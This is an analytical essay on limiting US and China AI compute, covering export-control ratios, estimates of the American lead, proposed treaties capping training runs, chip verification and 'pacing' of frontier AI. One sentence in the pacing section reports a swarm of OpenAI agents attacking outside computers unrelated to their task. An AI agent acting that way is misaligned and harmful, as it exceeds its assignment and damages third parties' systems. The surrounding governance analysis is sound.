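(100 + x) ÷ (10 + 0.5x)

| Case | A | B | Lead |
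|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 10 | 10:1 |
| A buys 20 units of the chip and B buys 10 | 120 | 20 | 6:1 |
| A's original 100 already include 40 units of the chip, and B buys 20 at once | 100 | 30 | 3.3:1 |
| After that, A triples its stock with newer chips that B may not buy | 300 | 30 | 10:1 |

A's lead over B shrinks whenever the ratio of B's purchases to A's is higher than the ratio of B's stock to A's. As purchases grow under the 50 percent ratio, the lead approaches 2:1. A 10:1 lead would hold only if B added no more than one unit for every ten that A adds, including chips B makes itself. If B makes two units while A adds 20, B can't buy any without reducing the lead.

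The third row is closest to the H200 rule, because that rule counts American purchases from earlier years. The fourth row shows why the damage might be temporary. CNAS notes that American computing power has grown about threefold a year, so the lead would widen again if exports to China stayed fixed. Supporters and critics of the sales disagree partly about what officials will decide next. If officials applied the same 50 percent to Blackwell chips and then to their successors, China would receive half as much of each new generation as the United States, and the lead would move towards 2:1 however fast the American stock grew.

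The Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, expects China to have computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2026, including chips it rents abroad, according to the German investor article *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026). If the United States had ten times as much, or 17 million, and China then received the full 890,000, China would have 2.59 million and the US lead would drop from 10:1 to about 6.6:1.

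### Estimates of the American lead

Ten to one is a convenient round number, and the published evidence gives a wide range around it.

| Period or date | Source | What it compares | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Epoch AI shares in CNAS | Computing power of AI supercomputers, by location | 5.3:1 |
| April 2026 | Phillips-Robins and Tan | National stocks, weighted by each chip's effectiveness | 9:1 to 12:1 |
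| 2026 | Epoch AI count in Koopmanschap and Barten | Number of chips, by owner | 14:1, or at most 17:1 |

The first ratio follows from Epoch AI's estimate that the United States had 74.4 percent of the world's AI computing power and countries other than the United States and China had 11.5 percent, which leaves 14.1 percent for China. Phillips-Robins and Tan do not show how they reached their range.

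In the last row, the US lead over China is 14:1 if American companies own all 15.7 million chips that Epoch AI traced to identified firms, compared with China's 1.12 million. The lead would be 17:1 if Americans owned every chip that China doesn't, but that figure must be too high.

These figures do not show that the lead tripled in a year. An American company's data centre in Malaysia counts toward the US total in an estimate by owner, but not in one by location. A count of chips also leaves out their speed. If American companies own newer chips on average, as is likely under export controls, their lead is larger in computing power than in number of chips. Negotiators of a treaty that set a ratio would first have to agree on what to count and how, as the naval experts did with half-built battleships.

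### What reached China

Licence records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) show that companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to Chinese buyers between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the Commerce Department approved 879,868. Tencent could buy 150,000, Alibaba 75,000, Baidu 43,000 and the carmaker BYD 4,000, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies that it says have links to the Chinese military.

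The total is close to the CNAS estimate of the allowance, but the rule applies to each product separately, and AMD's share looks much too large. *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (Mathur, 2026) lists approvals of about 75,000 AMD chips each for the ride-hailing company DiDi and for subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent, or about 225,000 in all. If CNAS was right about AMD's sales, American customers had bought only about 62,000 MI325Xs, which would limit exports to 31,000. AMD may have sold far more than CNAS thought, or the department may have treated the licences as upper limits, since AMD could hold a licence for more chips than it was yet allowed to ship. The published records are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

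China's government restricted deliveries more tightly than the American ratio did. In January its customs officials reportedly told shipping agents that H200s could not enter, and officials told companies to buy them only when necessary. By May about ten Chinese companies had American permission, but none had received a chip. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told the House committee that shipments had begun but were very few. That month the technology publication The Information reported that Beijing would allow limited purchases for training AI models, probably fewer than 200,000 in all, and wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for running them.

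ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under Chinese import licences in August, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Most of what each company could buy under its American licence had to stay outside the mainland. By early November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, while about 600,000 were held in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Chinese companies clearly wanted more, since a server with eight H200s cost over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market in October, three times as much as a year before.

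The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. A year earlier, the unofficial price of a server was about $37,500 per chip, including the rest of the server. Even at half that price, $2.4 billion would buy only about 128,000 chips. The remaining chips may have come through other sellers, or Nvidia may not yet have booked them as sales, but the sources may also have overstated the stockpile.

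On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China, The Straits Times reported in *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. She gave no reason and, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, did not say whether the halt was permanent. As of early December 2026, the 50 percent limit had probably never restrained H200 deliveries to mainland China.

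### Reasons for allowing the sales

Officials who favour the sales argue that the United States will do better if the world builds AI on American hardware. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Kessler said that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could help their Chinese competitors, according to the Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). When Alibaba buys H200s, Huawei may lose sales it needs to pay for its next design. Supporters add that the H200 is no longer a leading chip. By late 2026 it was two generations behind Nvidia's best, and the administration never agreed to Nvidia's request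 to sell Blackwell chips.

Beijing's behaviour partly supports this argument. It held back chips that its own companies badly wanted because it did not want to depend on American technology, so Chinese officials evidently also thought that large imports would weaken their domestic industry. But Beijing's resistance also meant that the policy could not achieve much of what its supporters hoped for, since a seller's market share depends partly on the buyer's government.

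The H200's age is a weaker point. Phillips-Robins and Tan point out that many of the world's largest AI supercomputers still used H200s in 2026, and a developer can compensate for their slower speed by using more of them. CNAS calculated that China's full allowance would provide nearly as much computing power as OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025.

### Tying sales to Chinese chips or to a target ratio

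Phillips-Robins, who advised the Commerce Secretary under Biden, and Tan accept that the Trump administration will sell chips but would set the limits differently, allowing only American chips that match the best chip China can already produce in commercial quantities. American companies could then compete with Huawei, but Chinese buyers would not automatically benefit when Nvidia improved its designs. By their figures, the H200 would fail this test because it is 32 percent faster than the 910C and has 50 percent more memory bandwidth.

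The proposal would limit chip exports according to the total US lead in computing power, with a target ratio of perhaps 8:1 or 9:1. With 17 million H100-equivalents in the United States and 1.7 million in China, a 9:1 target would allow China about 189,000 more and an 8:1 target 425,000, compared with 890,000 under the existing rule. Chinese factories could fill most of that allowance themselves. At 390,000 H200-equivalents a year, they would use up the 9:1 allowance in six months unless the American stock grew in the meantime.

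One part of the proposal lets American companies sell faster chips when Huawei brings out a faster one, while the other reduces the number they may sell when Huawei makes more chips.

Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs a House committee on competition with China, has proposed a stricter version. The United States would allow exports only while its total AI data-centre computing power was at least ten times China's. Intelligence agencies would estimate the ratio each year.

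Whether sales could continue would then depend on an estimate of China's chip stock, which experts already dispute. The Trump administration said in 2025 that Huawei could make 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. If all of them were 910Cs, the difference would be worth some 455,000 H200s. Against an American stock equivalent to 15 million H200s, that difference alone would decide whether China had 1.5 million, for an American lead of 10:1, or nearly 2 million, for a lead of 7.7:1. Sales could continue at 10:1 but would stop at 7.7:1. Smuggled chips and the age at which chips wear out add more uncertainty.

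Phillips-Robins and Tan object that if a yearly estimate were wrong, officials would approve or block a whole year of orders based on it, and any chips sold would remain in use for years after the estimate was corrected. They suggest that a government set the ratio to require a larger lead if it mainly fears underestimating China, and a smaller one if it mainly fears losing harmless sales.

China would also have reasons to distort the count. Under Moolenaar's rule, a government that wanted American chips would gain by hiding the ones it had. Under a limit tied to the quality of Chinese chips, it would gain by showing off a fast prototype, which is why Phillips-Robins and Tan would count only chips in volume production. The Warsaw Pact had a similar motive to understate its troop numbers in the 1970s, but it eventually had to provide a figure, whereas China has no such obligation under an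 American export rule.

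## Proposed treaties that cap AI training and chips

The American export rules bind only sellers. Some researchers have instead drafted agreements in which the United States and China would both declare their chips, admit inspectors and accept common limits. The proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would cap the size of every training run in the world. The proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would let computing power keep growing but put nearly every AI chip under the supervision of both governments. No government has adopted either plan.

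### A ceiling on each training run

Scher and colleagues published the MIRI draft in November 2025. They want to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to make it safe. They think this could take decades. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil had proposed a similar treaty in 2023. Its main provision was a worldwide ban on training above an agreed amount of compute.

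The MIRI limits are the same for every country:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

This limit caps each training run at the same level for every country, whether it owns 1.7 million chips or 17 million. A country may own any number of chips if it keeps the large groups of them under supervision, and it may use them all to run existing models.

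To see how much the limit of sixteen chips would slow a secret run, suppose each chip performs half of 10¹⁵ operations a second, about half of an H100's peak speed:

16 × 0.5 × 10¹⁵ = 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

10²⁴ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years

10²² ÷ (8 × 10¹⁵) = 1.25 × 10⁶ seconds, or about two weeks

An unmonitored site would therefore need four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the ban begins. But it could finish a run of 10²³ FLOP, which requires approval, in less than five months, and inspectors would have no routine reason to visit. A hundred such sites working together efficiently could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two weeks. The draft's definition of a cluster makes that illegal, but to detect it, investigators would have to notice the traffic between the sites or the purchase of 1,600 chips. Those chips would cost about $50 million at the 2025 price that Scher and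 colleagues give, which is about $500,000 for sixteen H100s.

The ban would cover training that companies already do. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴. They propose such a low limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low.

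The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement, and each could run its own checks on the other. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the two countries stopped, another might catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want every country to join, with export controls against those that refuse. If a country still tried to build superintelligence, the members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means.

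### Plan A and the division of chips

The second proposal is a scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues imagine that the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. They recommend this plan but do not expect it to happen.

*Executive summary*, by the blogger hardlyworking1, outlines a plan in which each country publicly declares its computing infrastructure and the whole world pauses training while governments negotiate. Training then resumes under joint rules, and the leading companies must publish their algorithms and give others access to their models.

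In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander describes how the chips would be supervised. He wrote some of the scenario's text but speaks only for himself. Chipmakers could supply only licensed customers. Owners would move their existing chips to licensed data centres called whitesites, where auditors from each country could inspect the other's chips and monitoring equipment. He expects engineers to need a year or two to get this equipment ready. The plan also leaves each side able to destroy the other's data centres if it is willing to lose its own, which Larsen and colleagues call "mutually assured compute destruction".

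In Alexander's account, both countries apply the same limit to what AI systems may be able to do and raise it together, but the account contains no ratio, freeze or ceiling for each country's chips. The scenario does cap the chips available for certain uses, according to the blogger 1a3orn's critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* At most 100,000 H100-equivalents could serve consumers with a full guarantee that the company keeps no record of their queries. The cap is 100 million with a weaker guarantee and 100 billion with none. These are worldwide totals, with no share reserved for any country.

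Without national quotas, each country's share would depend on what it had at the start and what it could make or buy afterwards. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts US computing power at about five times China's. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share, measured by electric power, at about 11 percent now and assumes that it will reach 15 percent by 2031. If Europe then has 5 percent and other countries 11, the United States would have 69 percent, or 4.6 times China's share. *Compute Forecast* acknowledges that measuring by electric power overstates China's computing power, because China's chips use more electricity for the same work.

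If that forecast is right, a freeze signed later would start China with a larger share and the United States with a smaller one. An equal ceiling at the American level would let China increase its stock about fivefold.

A national total also doesn't show how much computing power one project can use. In AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, a companion to an earlier scenario, Google has about 15 percent of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. In the scenario, China has 15 percent and puts two-thirds of it into a single national project. That project has 10 percent of the world total, which matches the top of OpenAI's range, even though the United States has five times as much computing power as China.

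### How to count the chips

Both plans require a list of existing chips as well as new ones. Factory records, which come from only a few companies, show how many chips should exist. Sales and customs records show who bought them, and inspectors can then count the chips in the buyers' data centres.

In a hypothetical case, a factory has made a million chips of one type. Inspectors find 950,000, and owners can prove that they scrapped another 20,000. The other 30,000 may have broken, been smuggled abroad or gone to a secret site. Investigators can calculate the size of the gap from the accounts, but they still have to trace individual shipments to find the reason for it.

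Nick Marsh, a visiting fellow who has worked with the AI Futures Project, thinks the United States could start before any treaty exists. His first step, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, is a register of every chip above a certain speed, with its owner and location. Intelligence agencies could find many foreign data centres because they are large and give off a lot of heat. At home, the government could probably use the Defense Production Act, a law on industry and national security, to make companies report their chips. The two countries could later compare their registers.

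The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount of computing power and its rough location among the things outsiders can check now or could check soon. Scher and Thiergart add that physical inspections could begin immediately if inspectors were allowed into data centres, while remote checks would require chips that can prove their location. Scher and colleagues would also use electricity data, informants and short-notice inspections to find undeclared sites.

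Rapid growth soon makes any count out of date, but it also makes part of the search easier. The total capacity of AI chips has multiplied by about 3.3 each year since 2022, according to the Croatian technology magazine Bug's *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*. At that rate, factories made about 70 percent of existing capacity within the past year, so investigators would be looking mostly for recent shipments, whose records and buyers should be easier to find.

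China's own production is probably the least reliable part of the count, since estimates of Huawei's output already differ widely. Auditors at the factories could record future production but would have to reconstruct earlier production from the company's books. China would have similar doubts about American records. Marsh wants talks to start early partly because China is moving more of its supply chain inside the country.

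Google's custom chips (TPUs) show how uncertain the outside estimates can be. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts their capacity at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. That 1.4 million spread is about 7 percent of the world total implied by Epoch AI's figures. Inspectors with access to Google's records and buildings should be able to narrow the range considerably.

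A register of data-centre chips would also leave out the processors in gaming machines, which can train AI, although less conveniently than specialised chips. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* considers the possibility that consumer production grows so much that one buyer could quietly acquire the equivalent of 5 to 10 percent of all the consumer hardware of 2026. If production seemed likely to double, Plan A would limit total sales through tradable permits, require chips that cannot train AI, or both.

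### What a small error hides

The AI Futures Project estimates that investigators could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Alexander. That would be very accurate by the standards of arms control. In the talks on troops in Central Europe, the two sides disagreed about almost a sixth of the soldiers in the Western estimate for the Warsaw Pact. But the missing 1.5 percent of a large stock would still be a lot of chips. The table uses the forecast of 1.7 million H100-equivalents for China at the end of 2026, a stock ten times as large for the United States, and the AI Futures Project's forecast of 100 million worldwide in December 2027, from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*.

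| Stock in H100-equivalents | Hidden by a 1.5% error | Hidden by a 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| China, 1.7 million | 25,500 | 85,000 |
| United States, 17 million | 255,000 | 850,000 |
| World, 100 million | 1,500,000 | 5,000,000 |

The United States has ten times as many chips as China, so the same percentage error could hide ten times as many chips there. A rule that allows each side a 1.5 percent error therefore leaves China facing the larger possible secret stockpile. To protect both sides equally, a treaty would have to set the allowed error as a number of chips, and the country with more chips would have to account for them more precisely.

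At half speed, 25,500 H100s would reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 22 hours. The MIRI draft therefore needs a nearly complete count, or good evidence that whoever has the missing chips cannot bring many of them together. Scher and colleagues similarly object to monitoring only new production, because the risk depends on how many chips are unmonitored, not on their share of the total. Supporters of that approach say that new chips will soon far outnumber old ones, but this would reduce only the unmonitored share.

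The share of chips a country hides matters more under Plan A because the supervised projects keep advancing. If production continued to grow by a factor of 3.3 a year, the hidden 25,500 chips would fall from 1.5 percent of China's stock to about 0.14 percent in two years. They could still train a model, but it would compete with models from much larger legal projects. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project thinks a country hiding 1.5 percent of its chips would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. This assumes that investigators have found the other 98.5 percent and that the most useful algorithms can be kept from the secret project, which would be difficult because the plan requires companies to publish their research. Partly for this reason, the AI Futures Project wants progress to come mainly from more chips rather than better algorithms.

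### Whether each side would have to trust the other's count

A critic of either plan can object that it depends entirely on declared chip counts that nobody should believe, because a country that hides chips will not declare them. Scher and colleagues agree with much of this objection. They reject a system of voluntary declarations because China would assume that the United States was hiding chips, and the United States would assume the same about China. Marsh likewise writes that the two main ways a deal could collapse are suspicion that a country has undisclosed chips and suspicion that it is misusing the chips it has declared.

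The proposals would have each side check the other's declarations against its own evidence. If China declares 1.7 million chips, for example, the United States can compare that number with factory output, electricity use, satellite images and foreign suppliers' records. An error large enough to matter under Plan A might show up in several of these, but someone hiding 25,500 chips could spread them over many ordinary buildings. Inspectors can reduce the need for trust but can't prove that a country has no more chips than it declared.

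Suspicion also affects which evidence a government accepts. An American agency might be confident that it had found a secret site but unwilling to reveal how, and China could then call the accusation invented. The whitesites would help settle disputes about the chips inside them, because both countries' auditors would see the same equipment, but would help much less with chips that neither side admits to owning.

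### When algorithms need less compute

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of three each year, so a fixed limit in FLOP keeps getting looser. After t years, the training needed to match what 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve at the start is:

10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ

At this rate, a tenfold improvement takes about 2.1 years. The last column below shows how long sixteen H100s would need at half speed.

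| Years after the start | FLOP needed for the same result | Time on sixteen chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 16 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 5 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 54 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 18 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 6 days |

After about 4.2 years, the requirement drops below 10²² FLOP. Anyone could then legally train such a model on sixteen chips without telling the authorities. To keep the same protection, the parties would have to divide the permitted number of unmonitored chips by three each year as well. The limit would fall from sixteen chips to five after one year and to less than one after three years.

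Published estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. OpenAI researchers found in 2020 that the computation needed for a standard image-recognition result had halved every 16 months. For language models, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that it halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. A tenfold improvement would take about four and a half years at the OpenAI rate, but about 17 months if the computation halved every 5 months. These studies measured results on standard tests, which may not improve at the same pace as the abilities a treaty would try to prevent.

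The average may also be a poor guide to progress on a small group of chips. Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the measured improvement appears only in large training runs, and that small models have gained far less. If so, sixteen chips would become dangerous more slowly than the table suggests. But improvement can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind most current language models, cut the required computation by a factor of 7.2, about two years' worth of progress at the usual rate. An invention that large could weaken a treaty before its members could meet.

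Under the MIRI draft, the parties could change the thresholds after the agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues want only a few countries to decide on changes, so that they can act quickly. The United States or China might still object if a lower limit hurt its companies more. The draft therefore also tries to slow improvement in AI methods by banning research that would lead toward superintelligence. Inspectors would check that approved training runs used only permitted methods, and officials would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They say they dislike restricting research but see no other way to keep ordinary computers from eventually becoming dangerous.

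Plan A would instead have companies publish their research, so that everyone can see a risky discovery and governments can agree to ban its use. It also aims to discourage algorithmic progress, but any progress that continues will limit how long the deal can work. Alexander writes that once someone can train a dangerous model on the sort of computers a university has, governments will no longer be able to rely on a deal between countries that distrust each other. He thinks they should use the years before then to solve the safety problem.

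Some readers objected that publication would spread the discoveries that make small groups of chips dangerous. One commented in the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, that current AI is relatively easy to govern because it needs so much computing power, unlike a system that could learn from very little data. Kokotajlo answered such criticism by saying that strict secrecy would also make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but that he was open to tighter restrictions if governments would adopt them. Neither approach deals well with a discovery that is simple and already public.

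### Who gains when existing models remain in use

The MIRI draft would freeze AI models by letting people continue using current systems while banning new ones of the same size. A company that had already trained a model with 10²⁶ FLOP could keep it, while a competitor would be limited to one-hundredth of that amount. The competitor could catch up only through better algorithms, which the draft also restricts.

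This would favour American companies at first. Scher and colleagues estimate that China is about six months behind, and 1a3orn puts the gap at perhaps eight. The United States would also have far more chips, so it could run many more copies of its models. Yet Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. The United States would keep its best existing models but could no longer use its larger stock of chips to train better ones. China would remain behind but would no longer have to worry that the gap was about to widen.

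That gap could disappear if China obtained the weights of the leading models. The closing date would also give companies a reason to hurry. A company that had completed 90 percent of a huge training run when the ban took effect would probably ask to finish, as Japan asked to keep the Mutsu in 1921. Its rivals would then want exceptions too. Scher and colleagues also favor stopping early because, if companies finish a dangerous model before the ban, governments have to control every use of it as well as all further training.

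Plan A, by contrast, would reduce the leaders' advantage. It requires companies to share their algorithms and allow access to their models, so dozens of firms around the world can catch up. Alexander argues that China would benefit from what he calls an enforced tie because it is losing now. The American companies that give up their lead would need some other reason to accept, such as fear of what happens if the race continues.

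### Would the two governments accept?

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib argued that China will refuse any agreement that puts it permanently in second place. He wants the United States to threaten trade restrictions to get China to accept mutual limits. His objection applies strongly to a freeze on national chip stocks. It applies less strongly to a common ceiling on training, although China would still begin with fewer chips and weaker models.

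Chinese officials have been suspicious of American proposals. When American and Chinese delegations met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side turned the conversation from the dangers of AI to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that China tends to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. A country with fewer chips has some reason to think so, since a limit may preserve the proposing country's advantage.

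1a3orn doubts that China sees itself as the loser. China leads the United States in batteries, robots, electricity generation and many other industries, and its leaders may not believe an eight-month gap in AI is dangerous. One of the scenario's authors conceded that this would weaken China's reasons to sign, but added that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That is plausible, but it means the two countries may never want the same agreement at the same time.

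1a3orn also objects to how the two countries would settle disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to learn on the job from small amounts of data. American regulators consider this dangerous, Chinese regulators do not, and the two presidents threaten and bargain until they agree on a ban. Larsen and colleagues describe the general rule as a majority of nations "weighted by bargaining clout". 1a3orn argues that governments normally sign treaties to replace such contests with fixed procedures, and that they would be especially reluctant to leave disputes to bargaining when each side could destroy the other's data centres. One side might also destroy the other's data centres for an unrelated reason, for example because its economy depended less on AI.

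The author who replied said that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better procedure. He argued that open research and mutual vulnerability would improve on the present situation even if governments had to settle disputes case by case. This is a fair defence of the plan as a direction for policy, but a government deciding whether to expose its data centres would want to know in advance what counted as a violation. Older treaties also led to disputes over what their terms covered. The Soviet Union and the other parties to the European treaty spent months arguing over 3,738 weapons, even with detailed definitions of a tank.

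1a3orn also warns that governments could read almost everything people do with AI, because the inspection equipment would give them physical access to the computers. The author replied that he expects worse surveillance without the plan, which he said would still work if a much larger share of AI use were private. Another reader doubted that governments would choose the private version when they could get the same security benefits without it.

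The MIRI draft faces a similar charge of enabling authoritarian rule. Scher and colleagues accept that officials could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They think having no agreement would be worse, because perhaps one to ten people would then end up controlling superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues also respond to critics who want stricter limits. Their draft allows data centres to remain, so a country could leave the agreement and start a large training run at once. If all of China's 1.7 million chips worked together at half speed, they could perform 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the limit, in about two weeks. Engineers would struggle to use so many chips on one run, but other governments would still have little time to respond. Scher and colleagues say that destroying the chips and the factories would extend the warning time to ten years or more. They rejected this because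 it would also take away the useful services that existing models provide, and they hope that close monitoring and a credible threat of enforcement would be enough.

The two groups disagree about how long a halt can last. Alexander notes that the American-Russian missile agreements survived for decades but have now ended, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He concludes that governments should expect an AI agreement to fail eventually and should make progress on safety while it holds. In response to proposals for a short halt, Scher and colleagues say that five years might reduce the danger substantially but might not be enough. They would rather prepare for a long halt that governments can end early.

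Domestic politics could prevent either plan from starting. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that an American president cannot reorganise the industry alone. Private companies own the data centres, Congress controls the money, courts would hear property claims, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent, which SALT II never got. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist and suggest reaching it in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures.

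In September 2026, Time's Charlie Campbell thought a sweeping deal to slow AI was unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on AI's worst risks (Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*). Two months later in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, but neither government explained how this would work (Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

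In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo now says the United States should first regulate its own companies, without waiting for China's consent, and then invite China to match it. He argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese developers build largely on American progress. One measure on his group's list would require companies to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and leave 20 percent for research and development. This rule would limit how each company divides its computing power, and it would not require a count of China's chips.

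## Limiting AI capability itself, or the size of a national lead

The draft treaties limit chips and training runs because inspectors can count them, but they are meant to prevent harm from what the finished models could do. A government could try to limit that directly, by capping how capable any model may be. It could also aim for a certain gap between its own models and a rival's, as the naval powers did with battleships. Both ideas came up in 2026, when the heads of several AI companies began to call for "pacing".

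In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers unrelated to their task. He said pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He wanted each company to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and companies in democratic countries to agree on limits. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

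### A delay no longer than the lead

Amodei wrote that a slowdown among democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", chiefly China's, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if the Americans slowed by more than that lead. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, quotes this passage alongside another in which he wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. How cautious American companies can be would then depend on how good Chinese models are.

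The lead fixes the total delay but not how the leader spreads it out. Suppose that A is L months ahead, that B continues at full speed, and that A drops to a fraction f of full speed. The gap closes by 1 − f months every month, so B draws level after:

L ÷ (1 − f) months

With a lead of seven months, A can stop for seven months or work at half speed for fourteen. Either way, it ends up seven months behind its original schedule and level with B. This assumes that B's progress does not depend on A's, which is doubtful because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models.

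The American lead is hardly long enough for the delay Amodei wants, by his own figures. He wrote in September that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. In November he put the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Democracies that slowed down alone would therefore gain a year at best and then have no lead left. Anthropic has argued that stricter enforcement of export controls and action against the copying of American models might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is about as long as the delay Amodei wants.

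He also gave a reason for preferring a lead to equality in an older interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. He worried that if the two countries were even, it would be rational for both to keep advancing the technology. This is a good argument against parity without an agreement, but a weaker one against an equal ceiling that both sides can verify, since neither could then pull ahead without the other finding out.

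Anthropic has since unilaterally postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is 12 to 23 percent of a lead of six to twelve months. But the national lead depends on the best American model, whichever company makes it, so a delay at Anthropic alone mainly helps its American competitors.

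A legal limit would reduce the whole country's lead. Amodei wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. If each wait delayed the next model by its full length, a twelve-month lead would last for four to six generations of models and a six-month lead for two or three. The actual loss should be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait.

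*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion article by Aditya Sinha in The New Indian Express, criticises Amodei for asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. Sinha draws on a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which two rivals each decide whether to race or pause. Their choices depend on the gap between them, the prize for winning, the harm from losing control of AI, and doubt about whether the prize exists. Under some conditions, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it. Sinha thinks Amodei expects this from China. In the model, the follower stops sprinting when it fears a catastrophe more, but a shortage of chips does not have the same effect.

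That result is a reason to share evidence of danger with China. Sinha says the essay gives this one sentence, compared with three paragraphs on chips. But export controls can still gain Amodei time if China keeps racing. If a chip shortage halved B's speed, A could stop for fourteen months instead of seven before B caught up.

### How large a lead would be enough

Qian spoke to people in Washington who wanted the United States to get further ahead before it slowed down. She asked them how far ahead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Judging from American policy, she concluded that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better".

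Naval officers in 1921 believed that an attacker needed a margin of about 1.5 to 1. Nobody has a comparable theory of how many months of lead in AI would keep a country safe or let it dominate another. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) criticizes Amodei for asserting the danger of a Chinese lead without saying which capabilities matter, by how much and for how long.

Qian thinks fear explains the missing number. Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones in general tests of ability, but Americans keep finding other signs that China is about to catch up. One is that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. But industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and Chinese AI companies are short of chips rather than power. Another is that Chinese scientists are returning from America. But by the count she cites, 87 of 100 Chinese-born or Chinese-trained researchers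 who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still there in 2025. A slowdown of some months would hardly change either factor.

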